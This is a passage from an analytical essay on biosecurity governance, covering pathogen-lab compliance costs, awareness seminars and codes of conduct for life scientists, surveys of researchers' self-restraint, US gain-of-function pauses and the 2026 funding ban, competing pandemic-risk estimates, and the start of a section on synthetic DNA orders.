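The comparison with doctors and pilots is only partly convincing. A doctor can take a licence to a new job, while a pathogen researcher needs an employer with a registered laboratory. Patients want a surgeon to follow proven methods, but research depends on people trying things that established scientists think unpromising, often with little money. The nuclear example is also partly discouraging, since the number of American university reactors has fallen by more than half since the 1970s. The Department of Energy helps the remaining reactors by supplying their fuel.

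Institutions can spread the fixed cost by sharing facilities. After 2001 the federal government helped to build two national and about a dozen regional laboratories for dangerous pathogens. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* collects advice from this network on running such laboratories within the rules. A small university can send a researcher to one of them instead of building its own secure laboratory. Berger and colleagues recommend this to scientists whose institutions have given up registration, but they warn that it works only if visitors can get clearance without long delays. The Federal Select Agent Program already allows one FBI check to cover work at several institutions. Hosts could rely on that check more, although some fear being liable for a visitor they have not vetted themselves.

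Governments can also pay for compliance directly. Berger and colleagues suggest dedicated funds and central offices that take over scientists' paperwork. Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades. A separate fund would at least show how much security costs, and officials would have to decide whether each requirement was worth the money. Public health laboratories have the strongest case for this funding because they have to recognise an attack when it happens.

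Transparent criteria matter most to newcomers, who have no contacts to tell them what inspectors will accept. One of the seven new registrations the programme approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019. An established laboratory can continue its work while it waits for a decision, but a young scientist may lose a grant or a job. AI companies that release a model only to approved users also have to decide who qualifies and how quickly to answer applicants.

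The criteria for listing an organism are just as important, because the cheapest way to lower compliance costs is to regulate fewer organisms. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes a structured method for deciding which organisms belong on the list. Scientists can already ask the programme to exempt a weakened strain, and the government must review the whole list every two years. In January 2025 it removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long-lasting fever and are common in livestock in much of the world. Laboratories had registered with the CDC for these three species more often than for any other organism.

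## Awareness campaigns among life scientists

In 2001, an Australian experiment accidentally produced a strain of mousepox virus that overcame vaccination. Mousepox virus does not infect people and is not on the American list of select agents, so the rules on access to those agents would not have covered the experiment. The danger was that somebody might try the same method on a human virus. Awareness campaigns are meant for research like this, where scientists have to notice the danger themselves.

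### Seminars on disputed experiments

In 2004 Malcolm Dando, who studies biological weapons treaties at the University of Bradford, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, began a series of seminars for working biologists. *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (Dando and Rappert, 2005) describes the first 25, all but one at British universities. Dando and Rappert used a slot in each department's regular seminar series, and usually fewer than 40 people attended. They showed slides about disputed experiments, asked whether anyone should have done or published them, and recorded the discussion.

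It was rare for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment. Few people knew about the Biological Weapons Convention. Nobody explained how ordinary research might help somebody make a weapon, even to reject the idea.

The most common objection to reviewing experiments in advance was that someone would do them anyway. Rappert and Dando replied that funders choose which science gets done, and that many tropical diseases receive little money compared with likely weapon agents. Saying this bluntly usually ended the discussion, which went better when they waited for a participant to mention funding and then asked how that fitted with research being inevitable. Some participants said that any result would spread whatever its authors did, while others said that published methods were too hard to repeat to be dangerous. If a method is that hard to repeat, a laboratory that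 withholds it is harder to replace than the first group assumed.

*In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, reports the same lack of awareness in other European countries, South Africa and the United States. The seminars eventually reached more than 2,500 participants in 13 countries, according to Dando's CV, published by the WFCC, a federation of microbe collections. They are good evidence of what biologists knew, but they don't show much about whether attending changed anyone's research, because Rappert and Dando analysed what participants said during the seminars.

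### Codes, courses and a student competition

Codes of conduct set out what a profession expects of its members. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, lists codes from the American Society for Microbiology, the Dutch science academy and amateur biologists, among others. In 2005 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention devoted their annual meetings to codes of conduct and agreed that codes should be voluntary and should not impede discovery. That year 68 national science academies declared that scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences. This rule excludes almost no research, because even dangerous work usually has a beneficial aim. The mousepox team, for example, was looking for a way to control plagues of mice.

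The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are more demanding. Scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University wrote them with a worldwide network of science academies. The ten principles ask scientists to consider misuse at every stage from planning to publication, and ask institutions to train their staff. Adoption is voluntary, and nobody seems to have measured whether it changes how institutions work. Britain's Royal Society argued in 2005 that a code would be more valuable if scientists had to consult it before starting new work than if it were only a reference document. The Dutch government's biosecurity office has since published a short checklist, the Dual-Use Quickscan, that researchers can use before starting new work.

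Dando and Rappert concluded that education had to come before codes of conduct, since people can't apply a code to a problem they have never considered. University teaching on dual-use research remains patchy. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, published in April 2026, describes awareness as insufficient and recommends making this teaching compulsory from undergraduate to doctoral level.

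In 2020 Dena Plemmons and colleagues published a randomised trial of a similar kind of teaching, ethics training in university laboratories that covered authorship and the handling of data. About four months after the training, members of the trained laboratories reported better discussions of research ethics. The trial did not test whether they behaved better, and it did not deal with misuse.

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, or iGEM, reaches students before they have fixed habits. Every year, teams from many countries engineer organisms to do something new. They must describe their safety precautions on forms and get permission to use organisms or genes that are not on an approved list. The organisers can disqualify a team that breaks the rules, while most codes of conduct have no such sanction.

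In 2021 iGEM added workshops on dual-use research. According to *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025), 15 teams identified a dual-use risk in their own project that year. One did so after an iGEM workshop, and three had attended similar workshops run by local associations. So most of the 15 apparently recognised the risk without such training. Judging how well the workshops work would also require knowing how many teams attended one and still missed a risk in their project.

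### Scientists who changed their work

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a 2007 survey of American life scientists, published as the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). The council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 of the association's members to take part. They asked respondents whether they had changed how they conducted or managed research because somebody might misuse it for bioterrorism.

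The figures are in the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. Of the 1,744 people who answered that question, 260, or 15%, had changed something. They could report more than one change:

| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Talked less about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a particular project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
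| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left an area of research altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Decided against submitting a paper | 24 | 1% |

Among those who considered their current research dual-use, 38% had made a change, compared with 11% of the others.

These numbers surprised most of the committee that ran the survey. In a show of hands at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had acted on such concerns. Journal editors saw little of this restraint because most of it happened before anyone submitted a paper. By 2008 the American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts. Authors had modified four for security reasons, and two others went unpublished because their authors would not give their full methods.

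The survey's main weakness is that only 15.7% of those invited completed it, and scientists who worried about misuse were probably more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents at some time, although the National Academies estimated that fewer than 10% of the country's life scientists were legally allowed to work with them. Some of this work probably dated from before registration became compulsory, but the gap also suggests a skewed sample. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist who presented the results, acknowledged this problem, according to FAS's *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*. He also stressed that some scientists had acted without being required to. The 260 who had changed something would make up 2.6% of everyone invited, even if nobody else had changed anything.

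The survey can't show that awareness campaigns caused these changes, because it took place six years after the anthrax letters, when new security laws were also changing how laboratories worked. It also doesn't show that the abandoned projects were dangerous. Some of the caution may have done harm. A few respondents wrote that universities should keep foreign students out of their laboratories, which the committee found disturbing.

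A newer survey suggests that most training still concerns accidents. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at a leading American university in early 2022 who altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They contacted 347 people, received 183 replies and kept 127 after removing those who had rushed or failed attention checks. While 70% had received formal training on laboratory accidents, only 13% had on deliberate misuse and 7% on the risks of releasing information.

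The Greene team also asked respondents how often they considered each risk and how often a typical scientist in their field should. Only 2 of 31 people considered deliberate misuse as often as they thought a typical scientist should, though 82% of those asked agreed, at least slightly, that considering it was unofficially their responsibility. Most thought that career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks or made no difference. The samples were small, and nearly everyone worked in laboratories with low-risk organisms, where there may be little to consider. Since most of these scientists already accepted the responsibility, setting aside time to consider misuse at the start of a project might achieve more than further appeals to conscience.

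### Grants under attack

Social pressure can change research much more than a seminar does, even when the research is not dangerous. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) uses its title phrase for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. For an earlier paper in *Science*, Joanna Kempner and two colleagues interviewed 41 American researchers in fields from neuroscience to computer science. About half felt constrained by formal limits such as funding bans, and even more felt the effect of unspoken rules, CBS News reported in 2005. Many learned only after publishing their work that it was forbidden.

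Kempner then used a political dispute to study what happens to scientists who are singled out. In July 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, but his proposal failed by two votes. That October a congressional employee mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

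For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of these, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from grant applications, so that a study of sex workers became a study of "women at risk". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy. About 10% said that the attack had strengthened their commitment.

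The scientists who replied may have been those whom the attack affected most. But 17% of the 82 respondents is 14 people, so at least 9% of everyone on the lists gave up some research after a threat that was never carried out. They avoided topics such as condom use and childhood sexual abuse, where a lack of research could itself cause deaths.

*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) found that the more conservative professors were, the more they reported censoring themselves on every disputed conclusion in the survey, including claims about bias in universities. This pressure to self-censor depends on what colleagues disapprove of, which may be unrelated to how dangerous the research is.

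If campaigners against dangerous biology used disapproval in the same way, they would probably stop some projects, but Kempner's results suggest that more scientists would continue their projects and describe them differently. That would be worse than open disagreement, because reviewers rely on honest descriptions to find the experiments that need attention.

### Committees and laws

In 2014 Germany's main research funder and its national science academy proposed that scientists control dual-use research themselves. They asked universities and institutes to write their own rules and set up committees to advise on security risks. They later suggested that existing research ethics committees, which were created to protect patients and volunteers in medical studies, could take on this role. The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, wanted education and a code of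 conduct too, but also a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before doing the most worrying work.

Salloch (2018) argues in *The dual use of research ethics committees* that professional self-control is not enough. Ethics committee members understand medicine, law and ethics, but they usually know little about terrorism or biological warfare, and intelligence services are unlikely to share secrets with them. As researchers, they also have an interest in letting research continue. In addition, a profession can discipline only its own members, and the person who misuses a result may be an outsider.

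The last objection is the weakest, because a committee that stops an experiment also stops outsiders from using its results. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because the committee members face the same pressures as the colleagues they assess. The researchers whom Dando and Rappert met spoke openly about having to publish and publicise their work to win the next grant. By March 2018 some German institutions had set up new committees and others were using existing ones, but some had no plans to assess such research. A law could at least require every institution to have a procedure for doing so.

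According to Rappert and colleagues, self-governance works only if scientists know enough to follow the rules and notice when others break them. Laws that rely on researchers to report their own projects have the same weakness. In the 2007 survey, 30% of those whose work fell into one of seven official categories of concern did not consider it dual-use. Some may have been right, since the categories only mark experiments for a closer look. But they would have reported nothing under a law that only required them to report dual-use research. Salloch also wants both self-governance and law, with scientists responsible for education and advice, and the state for high-risk research.

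### Warnings that inform the wrong people

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A warning about misuse can be one, because it tells people with bad intentions what to look for. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical books and journals. But in a 1999 memo that a journalist found on a computer in Kabul, Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

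The programme never led to an attack, so neither the literature nor the warnings were enough to produce one. The memo is still good evidence that public alarm can draw the attention of people who would otherwise have looked elsewhere. How much a warning reveals depends on what is already public. Rappert and Dando could discuss mousepox safely because the paper had been in print for years, but a warning about a method that nobody has tried might be the first description of it. The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 had to decide whether to take that risk.

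The seminar audiences disagreed about how to handle such results. Dando and Rappert told them a story, which they could not verify, about a team that made a finding similar to the mousepox result, published it in a specialist journal without drawing attention to its military use, and informed the authorities. Some participants thought this was the best solution. Others expected a journalist to notice the paper and write headlines about it anyway.

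Publicity was also a poor way to reach scientists. *New Scientist* reported the mousepox result in January 2001, yet four years later about nine in ten of the biologists at the seminars had never heard of it. Training inside laboratories can reach the people who might repeat such an experiment by accident, and it doesn't have to name untried methods. Timing also matters, as researchers in the survey by Greene and colleagues rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.4 out of 5 when designing a study and 3.3 when writing it up.

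## Virus experiments: pauses, reviews and a funding ban

In 2011, two influenza laboratories were writing up the results of their experiments. Some scientists thought the laboratories should not publish the results in full, and others thought they should not have done the experiments at all.

H5N1 is a bird influenza that rarely infects people and almost never spreads between them, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether genetic changes could let it spread through the air between mammals. With NIH funding, each produced a version that spread between ferrets in separate cages. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, but a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among humans.

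In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials meant to give those details to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a quick and lawful way to do it. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication. In March the board read revised versions of the papers, which made clear that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. It then approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*.

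In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind. They extended it until January 2013, and researchers with American funding waited until the government issued new review rules in February. No breach is known. As with the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders had agreed to the pause.

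### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but the disputed kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In the summer of 2014, three accidents at American government laboratories turned opinion against this research. Dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and a CDC laboratory sent out a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even good laboratories make elementary mistakes.

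On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could grant a waiver for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Researchers had complained that the order covered routine work, such as adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments.

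NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. If a project was likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the funding agency referred it to a department panel, which weighed the project's risks, benefits and alternatives. The panel reviewed three projects in the first five years. It approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and the public learned of the approval from a report in *Science* in February 2019.

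The number may be so low because few laboratories wanted to do such experiments, or because the funders referred too few of them. One grant suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology made hybrid bat coronaviruses. Mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the covid virus to have been its source. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began with an animal or a laboratory.

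In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that covered more pathogens than the earlier rules and required institutions to identify risky projects themselves before a federal department reviewed the most dangerous ones. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to replace it. According to a notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH then announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Reason (2025) reported that September that the White House had missed its deadline, and the new policy came out nearly eleven months late.

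### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. It applies to any microorganism or toxin, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious losses to farming.

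The seven outcomes are:

- making the organism more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct organism.

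Most of these categories go back to a National Academies report of 2004, which asked reviewers to look more closely at such experiments. The new policy forbids federal funding for them, and it sorts other research as follows:

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially have one of the seven outcomes and serious consequences | Allowed if an independent review finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research |
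| Research in countries of concern, or abroad by institutions or people of concern | Prohibited |
| Other foreign research that could reasonably pose a threat, in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work |

A project's lead scientist must state in writing whether it falls into either of the first two categories. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to analyse the risks and benefits. A designated official certifies every application for federal money. A single national body then reviews the doubtful projects, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national security cases. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not covered.

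The policy calls this body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the work. It is more independent than an agency reviewing its own grants, but it does not meet the standard set by Evans and colleagues, who wanted the people who rule on research to be independent of the people who pay for it.

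Scientists who discover that their research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They and their institutions can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years, even if they only failed to recognise the change. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that a wrong certification could expose an institution to claims under the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share.

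Privately funded research remains legal. An institution that takes any federal money for the life sciences must check all its projects, including those that a company or foundation pays for, and report the risky ones to its main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly" encourages the institution to stop the dangerous ones. A company with no federal funding has no such duty, although ignoring the policy might count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. The policy also does not cover purely computational work unless a country or institution of concern is involved, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but may not use federal money to make it.

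### Deciding what counts

A definition of gain-of-function research has to specify which virus the modified one is compared with. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined the spike protein of the mild omicron variant of the covid virus with the rest of the original strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. The hybrid was therefore much more dangerous to mice than omicron but somewhat less dangerous than the original strain. The university argued that this was not gain-of-function research, and several outside scientists argued that it was.

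The 2026 policy does not settle such cases. "Altering the host range", for example, could describe adapting a human virus to mice, which usually makes it less suited to people. Regulators expect a company developing an antiviral drug to find out how the virus becomes resistant to it, but conferring resistance is on the list. The requirement of serious societal consequences is supposed to exclude such harmless work. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against those consequences. The apparently absolute ban therefore depends on a judgement of risks and benefits. Scientists have to make that judgement before they apply, and may face penalties if they get it wrong.

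Experience since 2025 suggests that officials will interpret the words broadly. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on scientists' reactions, reports that NIH paused 40 projects under the executive order, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody research. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter oversight for more than a decade, told Huxiu that the policy might be both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

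The government's answer is that scientists know their own experiments best and should be accountable for them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, listed accountability among the policy's three principles. A fixed list of pathogens is easy to evade, and the mousepox experiment of 2001 used a virus that was on no such list. But with a list, scientists know in advance which experiments are covered. Under a vague rule with a five-year penalty, many will give up experiments that the national body would have allowed.

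News reports, including CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expected the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026. The policy's text sets no single starting date. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Little had changed by 16 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page, which lists new rules for researchers and had entries up to that day, still listed the policy under future changes. It included no NIH guidance on the ban, although NIH had issued guidance on synthetic DNA three days earlier.

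Any delay mainly affects the paused projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, says the suspension will end only when both the guidance and the review body exist. The tuberculosis researchers therefore had more to gain than to lose from the start of the ban, since it would at least give them a body to apply to.

### Two estimates of the risk

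In the journal *mBio* in December 2014, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate of the danger. They estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent influenza virus that spreads easily.

They began with accidents at American laboratories working with select agents at biosafety level 3, the second highest. These laboratories had reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Outbreak models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a laboratory will cause a pandemic in a given year.

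They combined this with an estimate of how many people a pandemic would kill. If between a quarter and a third of humanity caught the virus, and between 1% and 60% of those infected died, it would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. The expected toll is then between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This average is high only because a pandemic, though rare, would kill so many people; in nearly every year nobody would die. With Alison Galvani of Yale, Lipsitch also calculated that ten such laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one infection. The figures above imply that they would have between a 1% and a 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

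Fouchier replied in the same journal in early 2015 that his own experiments would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. If he is right, the expected toll is about 0.04 deaths a year even if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, so the size of the pandemic hardly matters to the dispute. Nearly all of the gap comes from different estimates of how likely a worker is to become infected and how likely the infection is to spread.

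Fouchier objected to using an average infection rate for all laboratories. He counted infections per worker instead of per laboratory, because only a few experienced people did these experiments. He lowered the rate further because they used sealed cabinets and breathing equipment that an ordinary level 3 laboratory lacks. On the chance of an infection spreading, he pointed out that his staff were vaccinated against H5N1, had antiviral drugs at hand and would go into quarantine after an accident. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people.

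Some of these criticisms are fair. The infections in the American data came from organisms that rarely or never pass between people, and are weak evidence about influenza. A laboratory with better equipment should also have fewer accidents than average. But Fouchier had no accident records from which to measure how much each precaution helped, and he multiplied many reductions together to get his result, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If instead all three fail together once in 1,000 times because a worker does not notice an exposure, and so takes no drugs and does not go into quarantine, the combined risk is about a thousand times higher.

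Real accidents suggest that safeguards do fail together. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS and passed it on before anyone recognised the outbreak. Nine people fell ill and one died. In 2013 a researcher in Kawaoka's laboratory was pricked by a needle contaminated with an altered H5N1 virus and quarantined at home, which NIH considered inadequate, *USA Today* later reported. Nobody was infected.

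Fouchier's estimate also doesn't account for the possibility that his calculation is wrong. His interval of 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, so no experience could confirm it. If there is a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct instead, the risk is one in a million per year, about 33,000 times his estimate. The true risk is probably much closer to the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range than to Fouchier's number, at least for a laboratory as well equipped as his.

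During the funding pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks. In its report of about 1,000 pages, the firm mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones, because laboratories had kept too few records of human error for it to estimate the absolute risk. Neither Fouchier's calculation nor Lipsitch and Inglesby's covers theft, or the chance that someone elsewhere would deliberately make the virus using a published result.

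### What the experiments are for

Supporters of the experiments claim two main benefits. If scientists know which genetic changes let a bird virus spread among mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from farms and wild birds and respond early. They can also choose which strains to prepare vaccines against before a pandemic starts. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the H5N1 work, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that staying ahead of that threat justified the risk. W. Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research on similar grounds in August 2026. *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports that some specialists fear the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

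Simon Wain-Hobson, a French virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, has opposed the experiments since 2011. In *Headwinds and harm*, he replies that Lipkin and Fischhoff confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine. He supports research on dangerous natural viruses. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, doctors could reassure the public because earlier research had shown that it passes between people only with difficulty. In *The Fauci factor*, he adds that nobody weighed the risks and benefits of the H5N1 experiments beforehand, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus.

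The last point is weaker than it looks, because a study of influenza can be useful in an influenza pandemic even if another virus causes one first. When H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024, scientists checked its genes for changes linked to infection in mammals. But they knew many of these changes from natural strains and safer experiments, and the effect of a change often depends on the rest of the virus. Surveillance is also patchy, data from farm samples can take weeks to reach a public database, and a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Vaccine makers mainly need to know how the immune system recognizes the surface of the circulating virus, which they can study without making the virus more transmissible.

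Even at the lowest estimate of the danger, each year of work by one laboratory would have to prevent 2,000 deaths to offset the number it would be expected to cause. The economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimate that influenza pandemics kill roughly 720,000 people a year on average over the long run, so the work would have to prevent about 0.3% of one year's average toll. That is conceivable, particularly as knowledge remains useful for many years. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the expected deaths from a single laboratory-year would be about twice the average annual toll.

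### Looking for viruses in the wild

Some virologists look for dangerous viruses in nature. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development started DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme. Washington State University was to lead teams that would collect more than 800,000 samples from wild animals in up to 12 countries. They expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses and then work out which could infect people. An earlier programme, PREDICT, had spent about $200 million over ten years and found more than 1,000 viruses, but gave no warning of covid.

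Some critics objected that collectors who handle bats in remote caves may catch a virus that would otherwise have stayed there. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried about what would happen if the programme succeeded. A public, ranked list of viruses likely to cause pandemics would help vaccine developers a little, since they can't test a vaccine in people against a disease that nobody has. It would help an attacker much more, because many laboratories can now make a virus from its published genome. Supporters answered that people are already exposed to these viruses every day, and that countries with more trained staff and better laboratories find outbreaks sooner.

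The agency ended DEEP VZN in 2023, less than two years after it began, and said that its priorities had changed. That September, *The BMJ* reported that White House officials and members of Congress had questioned the program's risks. The agency could still have spent the money on less risky work, such as testing sick people and farm workers for infections that have already crossed from animals. But it did not announce a replacement on the same scale, and the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025.

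### Whether the work stopped or moved

Defenders of gain-of-function research often argue that a pause in one country only moves the work to other countries. The ability to do it does exist elsewhere. In May 2013, four months after the voluntary pause ended, a team in Harbin, China, published a study of H5N1 hybrids that spread between guinea pigs. By 2023, researchers at King's College London and George Mason University had counted 51 operating laboratories worldwide at the highest safety level, and 18 more under construction or planned.

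There is little sign that the earlier pauses moved much work abroad, although nobody has counted systematically. Fouchier already worked in the Netherlands and Kawaoka had a second laboratory in Tokyo, so they were better placed than most to replace American money. Yet both were still seeking American approval for such experiments years after the 2014 pause began. Sealed laboratories, trained staff and ferrets are expensive, and few funders want to be responsible for this kind of work. These projects therefore seem to have been harder to replace than the objection implies, at least for a few years.

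If the work did stop, the value of the pause depends on how risky the work was, which is disputed. Eleven projects stayed on hold for a little over three years, or about 35 laboratory-years. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, if every project was as dangerous as the H5N1 work, the pause avoided between a 0.35% and a 3.5% chance of a pandemic. Most of the projects were probably less dangerous than that, so even the lower percentage may be too high. By Fouchier's figures, the pause avoided almost no risk. The government used the time to commission the Gryphon report and write the 2017 framework, under which it then reviewed three projects. The pause delayed some experiments and may have discouraged others, but it did little to improve the rules that followed.

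A permanent funding ban could have different effects from a temporary pause. Scientists will wait three years for a grant, but they have more reason to look for other sponsors or countries when the ban has no end date. The United States also loses influence over laboratories it stops funding. Fouchier followed American conditions because he had American grants, and a foreign laboratory without such grants does not have to report its accidents to NIH. However, many governments and journals pay attention to American rules, so the ban makes it harder for a foreign funder to call such research normal practice.

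The annual reports on privately funded work will provide some evidence on this question, because they should include any forbidden project that a university has moved from a federal grant to private money. The agencies will pass this information to the White House but treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so the public may not learn how much of the work continued.

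## Orders for synthetic DNA and access to pathogen data

Someone who intends to build a dangerous virus will not apply for an NIH grant, so a funding ban won't stop them. But they may still have to buy material that a seller can refuse to supply. For a nuclear bomb, that material is enriched uranium or plutonium. Biology has no exact equivalent, but DNA made to order comes closest.

### Why biology has no uranium

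Pathogens are harder to guard than uranium because they can multiply from a tiny sample and many occur in nature. This already limits what the rules for pathogen laboratories can do. The equipment is also hard to control because breweries, hospitals and schools use much of it.

People can also copy some organisms from their genetic sequence, without a natural sample. In 2002 American scientists built poliovirus this way, using its published sequence. The virus that causes covid has a genome of about 30,000 letters, which takes up less space on a computer than a photograph. But turning a sequence into a virus requires physical DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. They submit a sequence through a website and receive the DNA by post.

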